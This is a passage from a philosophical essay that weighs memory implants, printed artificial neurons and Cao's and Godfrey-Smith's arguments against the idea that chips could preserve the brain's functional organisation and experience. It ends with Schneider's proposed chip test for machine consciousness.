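Memory implants work deeper in the brain, in the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events. One of its areas, CA3, sends signals to another, CA1, which passes the results on to the rest of the brain. *Advances in neuroprostheses*, a 2026 review, describes the aim as replacing a damaged part of this circuit. Electronics record activity on one side of the damage and stimulate cells on the other.

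One design records firing in CA3, uses a mathematical model fitted to each patient to calculate how CA1 would normally respond, and stimulates CA1 in that pattern. Mo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural decoding, memristive materials, and adaptive control frameworks*, report that it was tested in eight patients with epilepsy or brain injury. The patients did about 35 per cent better at picking out a picture they had seen shortly before. The current alone is unlikely to explain the benefit, because stimulating the hippocampus without such a model often makes memory worse. Mo and colleagues warn that people have over-generalised from small trials in this field.

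Like the chips in the thought experiments, the model has an output that depends on its input roughly as the pathway's output does. But it copies the relation between two groups of recorded cells, not the work of each cell. It also replaces no neurons, since the patient's CA3 and CA1 stay in place and the device adds to whatever signals still pass between them.

Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) tested a later, simpler version in *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall*. They worked with 14 epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors could locate their seizures. The patients looked at pictures of animals, buildings, plants, tools and vehicles while the researchers recorded single cells. A model used the four seconds of firing around the moment a patient touched each picture to derive a pulse pattern for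 each category, leaving out anything the categories had in common. In a later session, the researchers delivered these fixed patterns while the patient studied new pictures, then tested which pictures the patient recognised.

Memory changed significantly in 22.4 per cent of the combinations of patient and category, with almost two improvements for every decline. Among patients with impaired memory who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, the figure was 37.9 per cent, with more than four improvements for every decline. Roeder and colleagues say that the patterns were not very accurate and need to improve before they can help consistently.

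A fixed pattern copies even less of the functional organisation than the earlier model does, because the stimulator plays the "animal" pattern in the same way whatever CA3 is doing. A fixed pattern can therefore improve someone's memory without taking over the role of the cells it was recorded from.

Even a complete hippocampus made of chips would be a poor test of the laws. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides form few new memories, but they still see, hear and hold conversations. A chip that replaced part of the visual cortex would be a better test, because damage there can take away visual experience.

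### Artificial neurons that make living cells fire

In April 2026 engineers showed that a printed device could make brain cells fire much as a neighbouring neuron would. According to Northwestern University's *Printed neurons communicate with living brain cells*, the engineers make the device by printing an ink on to flexible plastic. The ink contains flakes of molybdenum disulfide, a semiconductor, and graphene, a conductor, along with a polymer that they break down only partly. When current flows, the polymer breaks down further but unevenly, until all the current passes through one narrow filament. This produces a sudden pulse, like a neuron's spike. The engineers can adjust the device to produce single spikes, steady firing or bursts.

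The researchers then applied the device's signals to slices of mouse cerebellum. The artificial spikes had about the same shape and duration as natural ones, and Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells* reports that the mouse cells fired at the same pace as the device. Mark Hersam, who led the work, says that earlier artificial neurons made of organic materials were too slow and those made of metal oxides were too fast.

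The device copies a neuron's electrical output, but in this experiment it stimulated living cells and did not replace any. A replacement would also have to respond to signals from its neighbours. Timothée Levi, who works on artificial neurons in Bordeaux, told Live Science that researchers can control living neurons this way only for a short time. Hersam says the main problem now is to combine devices that mimic different parts of the brain into working circuits.

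Other devices copy different functions of neurons. In 2025, engineers at UMass Amherst announced one that works at 0.1 volts, about a tenth of what earlier versions needed and close to the voltage of living cells. They say only that it could connect to such cells. *Organic Transistor‐Based Neuromorphic Electronics and Their Recent Applications*, a 2026 review, describes a device in which two transistors act as a neuron's sodium and potassium channels. It reproduces 15 of about 20 known features of neurons and can fire about 100 times a second. In mice, it has detected sodium and triggered stimulation of the vagus nerve. Another organic device changes its behaviour when dopamine is present.

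*Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) compares artificial neurons with recordings from a monkey's cortex. A single device could be switched between the firing styles of several kinds of neuron, but its firing only resembled the recordings, and it performed no function in the monkey's brain. The paper calls it unlikely that anyone will reproduce a whole brain in hardware in the near future. *Neural vs Neuromorphic Interfaces*, a 2025 review, describes organic devices that connect two living cortical neurons as an artificial synapse, though they still lack important properties of real synapses.

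Size is another obstacle. One organic neuron with an unusually wide range of firing rates takes up just under 37 square millimetres. Replacing all of the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain with devices that size would take about three square kilometres. Chalmers would call this a merely technical problem, and for the purposes of his principle it is, but some of the obstacles may be more than technical.

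### Everything that a neuron does to its neighbours

Suppose surgeons replace one neuron in the visual cortex with a chip and leave the surrounding cells alone. To preserve the brain's functional organisation, the chip must affect those cells as the neuron would have, and continue to do so as the brain changes.

The timing of a signal can have lasting effects. At many synapses, the connection grows stronger if a signal arrives just before the receiving cell fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. A chip that sent its spike a few milliseconds late could therefore weaken a connection that the neuron it replaced would have strengthened. The receiving cell might then not fire the next time the patient saw the same object.

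This ability to change, which neuroscientists call plasticity, also makes each neuron a very complicated component. Chalmers's definition of organisation can include plasticity if the strengths of a neuron's synapses count as part of its state. But a neuron with 7,000 synapses, each of which can have any of ten strengths, has at least 10^7000 states. Chalmers allows a chip to look up its next state in a table, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could build a table with that many entries, and the chip would have to calculate its next state instead.

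Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that much of what a neuron does is not electrical signalling. ATP, the molecule that cells use as fuel, also carries signals between them. A battery-powered chip wouldn't need ATP as fuel, but it would still have to detect and release it in the right amounts. Nitric oxide is harder to imitate because it doesn't stay at synapses. It passes through cell membranes and acts on structures inside the cells it reaches, as Schwitzgebel (2026) explains in *AI and Consciousness* when summarising Cao's argument. A neuron can therefore affect its neighbours without any connection that surgeons could copy with a wire.

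Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, make it harder to replace neurons with chips. Astrocytes, one type of glia, help regulate synapses, and in fruit flies they directly control some behaviour, such as the startle response. Cao also cites an experiment in which mice learned better after receiving human glial cells. The chip would therefore have to exchange the right chemicals with glia. If chips replaced the glia too, they would have to copy the glia's effects on blood vessels and on any remaining neurons.

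The table compares these demands with the artificial neurons and synapses described above. It also includes the electric fields that large groups of neurons produce together, which matter to Godfrey-Smith's argument below.

| What a replacement must copy | What the devices do so far |
|---|---|
| Spike shape and timing | match natural spikes well enough to make living cells fire |
| Chemical signals | respond to a few substances, such as sodium and dopamine |
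| Plasticity | some artificial synapses change with the timing of spikes |
| Nitric oxide and other diffuse molecules | nothing comparable |
| Electric fields across many cells | nothing comparable |
| Exchanges with glia | nothing comparable |

### Why the material might matter to the function

Cao thinks the organisation of a brain is much less likely to be possible in many materials than functionalist philosophers have often assumed, because a function limits what can perform it, and the limits get tighter as the function gets more complicated. A mousetrap can be made of wood or plastic, but something that has to detect ATP, release nitric oxide, respond to thousands of chemical changes and rewire itself while running may have to be very like a neuron.

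Cao gives the example of colour. A brain's pinkish grey has nothing to do with how it works, but probably no set of green materials could do everything a brain does. A green functional duplicate of a brain would then be nomologically impossible, even though no law about minds mentions colour. Similarly, even if the role law is true and experience depends only on functional organisation, experience might still occur only in things made of neurons.

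One reply is that a computer inside the chip could calculate the effects of all this chemistry, with small devices at the edge to release and detect the molecules. Cao answers that even if this calculation is possible in theory, it may be impossible in the time and space available. Simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a thousandth of a second takes an enormous amount of computing. If a chip had to do this for every protein in a neuron, and keep up with the living cells around it, the laws of physics might make the task impossible, however good the engineering.

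How much of a neuron's detail a chip must reproduce depends on how much of that detail affects the neighbouring cells. Engineers predict the pressure in a tyre without following every molecule of air, and perhaps a chip could calculate a neuron's effects from average concentrations. Cao doubts this would work, because processes at many scales in a neuron affect one another and no single scale captures what matters. But the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao discusses, points out that living things keep their functions stable while their materials constantly change. If a brain keeps working despite most changes in its own molecules, it may also keep working despite most of the differences between a chip and a neuron. Cao has made a strong case that a chip that copies only spikes would leave out something important, but the case that only a neuron would do is weaker, because it depends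 on how much variation the brain tolerates, which nobody knows yet.

Cao is also more hopeful that a device might reproduce one specific capacity under restricted conditions, as a memory implant tries to do, because far fewer properties of the neurons would matter.

Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, credits Cao with changing his mind on these questions, but makes a different point. He thinks the idea of a perfect functional duplicate in another material doesn't really make sense, because two systems can only be functionally similar to some degree. If a process takes a millisecond longer in the chip, that is a tiny functional difference, and these differences add up as chips replace more neurons. A patient's behaviour would change too, at least in its fine timing, so the fading argument could not assume that everything except experience stays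 the same.

Chalmers replies in *The Conscious Mind* that neurons are noisy, so a brain in a given situation could do any of a range of slightly different things. A chip only has to produce something within that range to do as well as the neuron. Godfrey-Smith answers that their own activity changes neurons, and that looking at one operation at a time hides how the differences build up.

That is true, but random noise builds up in a living brain as well. If we could run the same brain twice from the same starting point, the two runs would soon differ, yet nobody would conclude that the brain had lost its functional organisation in one of them. The fair test is whether a brain with chips drifts in ways that the original brain could have drifted. A defender of the role law needs some tolerance for such differences anyway, since otherwise no two human brains would share an organisation, and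 the law would never apply to more than one person. Godfrey-Smith's argument shows that the defender has to specify how much tolerance the law allows, which is harder than it sounds, but it doesn't show that chips would fall outside the limit.

### Electric rhythms in a fly

Godfrey-Smith also suspects that experience depends on a combination of two kinds of activity in nervous systems. Neurons send signals from cell to cell, and they also produce slower electrical rhythms across large parts of the brain, which electrodes on the scalp can pick up. His evidence includes an experiment on fruit flies by Martyna Grabowska and colleagues, who showed each fly two objects that flickered at different rates. Flies usually prefer the larger object, and its flicker rate showed up more strongly in their brain activity. The researchers then used light to switch on a reward circuit in the fly's brain to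 make the smaller object more attractive. The brain's own faster rhythm, of 20 to 30 cycles a second, then synchronised with the flicker of the smaller object.

This suggests that such rhythms have something to do with attention, even in a very small brain. Whether a chip would need to produce them depends on what they do. If the electric fields affect how nearby neurons fire, they are part of the brain's functional organisation, and the role law already requires them. If they are only a by-product, a law that required them would be about the realiser. The fly experiment shows only that the rhythm accompanies attention, so it doesn't settle which is right. Another doubt, raised by Block, is that the flickering electric lights around us might be expected to disturb our rhythms but have no obvious effect on experience. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question and leaves it open.

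He allows that an artificial system might have experiences if its hardware really produced large-scale electrical patterns like a brain's, rather than merely calculating them. For a dualist, this would be another law that requires a certain mechanism, like the one based on Block's suggestion about electrochemical signals. It would exclude the simulated brain, and also a chip brain with purely digital links unless someone added circuits to produce those patterns.

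### An invariance principle with nothing to apply to

None of this refutes organisational invariance, because the principle is conditional. Chalmers's answer to Searle about the paralysed patient works here too, and Cao agrees that the argument is compatible with the principle.

But if Cao is right, the principle has very little bearing on machines. It would apply to other brains made of neurons, including any that biologists might grow in a laboratory, and perhaps to nothing else. The role law and the mixed law would then have the same implications in every case that nature permits. Knowing that organisational invariance was true would not help anyone work out whether a particular machine had a toothache.

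Even if Cao is wrong, engineers will build rough copies long before they build exact ones, and the invariance principle doesn't cover rough copies. It doesn't imply that nearly the same organisation brings nearly the same experience. That claim may be false, since a fairly small increase in the dose of an anaesthetic can take a patient from drowsy to unconscious. It also requires some way of measuring how close two organisations are. A device with 15 of the 20 known features of neurons doesn't thereby have three quarters of an experience, and nobody can say how close a chip comes to a neuron if it fires perfectly but gives off no nitric oxide.

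A defender of the role law can describe the brain more coarsely, perhaps including only which neurons fire and when. Artificial devices could then satisfy the law much more easily. But the defender would need a reason to think that experience depends on the pattern of firing and not on the chemistry. Invariance isn't such a reason, because it is only the claim that *some* level of organisation is enough.

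### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a way to test whether chips can support experience. *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes it in detail. Doctors temporarily suppress the activity in a small region of someone's brain and let a chip do its work. The subject then considers whether any experience has gone missing. If the visual field has a hole in it or sounds have become faint, the subject says so and the doctors stop. If nothing seems missing, they move on to another region. If the subject still notices no loss after chips have replaced the whole brain, Schneider would conclude that chips of this kind can support experience.

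Schneider doesn't expect silicon to copy a brain down to the smallest detail. She thinks it is an open question whether chips could match it at a coarser level, and she worries that they might do so without supporting experience. After all, much of what a human brain does happens without experience, such as working out an object's shape from the light that reaches the eye.

A single failure would be weak evidence against silicon, since the doctors might have wired the chip badly. Only repeated failures with well-made chips would suggest that silicon was at fault. A success is supposed to be stronger evidence. Schneider trusts reports from someone who has had one small part of the brain replaced, though not from someone whose whole brain is already silicon. She thinks experience is unlikely to vanish all at once when a small region changes, so the subject should be able to notice any losses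 as they gradually appear.

Udell and Schwitzgebel doubt this, partly because of the audience problem, which also affects Chalmers's argument. They add that a gradual change can be easier to miss than a sudden one. But the main difficulty arises even with a single chip. If the chip sends the rest of the brain exactly what the tissue would have sent, the subject will say that nothing is missing, whether the role law or the mixed law is true. Switching back to the original tissue doesn't help, just as flipping the switch doesn't help in the dancing qualia argument. Under a law on which experiences themselves alter what neurons do, however, losing an experience might affect the report.

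### What a flawed chip could reveal

Real chips would be imperfect, so their users might well report losses. A patient with a chip in the part of the visual cortex that handles colour might say that everything on the left now looks grey. This would be good evidence that something has gone wrong with the patient's experience. It would also show that the chip was sending different signals from the ones the tissue used to send, because with the same signals the patient would not have said this. Both the role law and the mixed law allow for a loss of colour when the organisation changes, so a report of loss favours neither of them.

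We could learn more about which functions matter from an imperfect chip. Suppose engineers build one that copies the spikes of the tissue it replaces and ignores nitric oxide, glia and everything else. If the patient sees, learns and reports normally for a year, that would be evidence against Cao's view that the rest is essential. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of this result is 0.9 if spikes are enough for normal function and 0.1 if the rest is essential too. The result is then nine times as likely if spikes are enough, so someone who began with even odds should become 90 per cent confident that they are. The result would not change the odds between the role law and the mixed law.

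If the patient gets worse instead, engineers can add features to the chip one at a time. A chip that worked only once it released nitric oxide would show that the gas is part of the functional organisation, and that a role law that mentions only spikes is too coarse. The same would be true of the functional half of the mixed law if it too mentions only spikes.

Some failures would be especially useful. With one chip, a patient might sort coloured cards correctly when asked to guess but insist that they all looked grey, much as people with blindsight can guess at lights they say they can't see. Engineers could compare that chip with one that restored both the sorting and the reports of colour, to find which connections made the difference. Organisational invariance doesn't specify which organisation goes with seeing colour in humans, and this comparison would help to identify it.

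Udell and Schwitzgebel suggest a similar use for Schneider's test. Some theorists, including supporters of integrated information theory, care about how a system is organised inside as well as what it does. If a whole brain were replaced at once, the replacement might behave normally but work very differently, for example with hardly any feedback. Replacing the brain region by region could reveal such differences, because each chip has to work with the living tissue around it. The test would then check the wiring, and the theorist would use a theory, not the patient's word, to decide whether the wiring was enough for experience. The test would still not reveal all the wiring, since a chip could interact correctly with the surrounding tissue and have no feedback inside it. Engineers could find that out more easily by looking at the chip's design.
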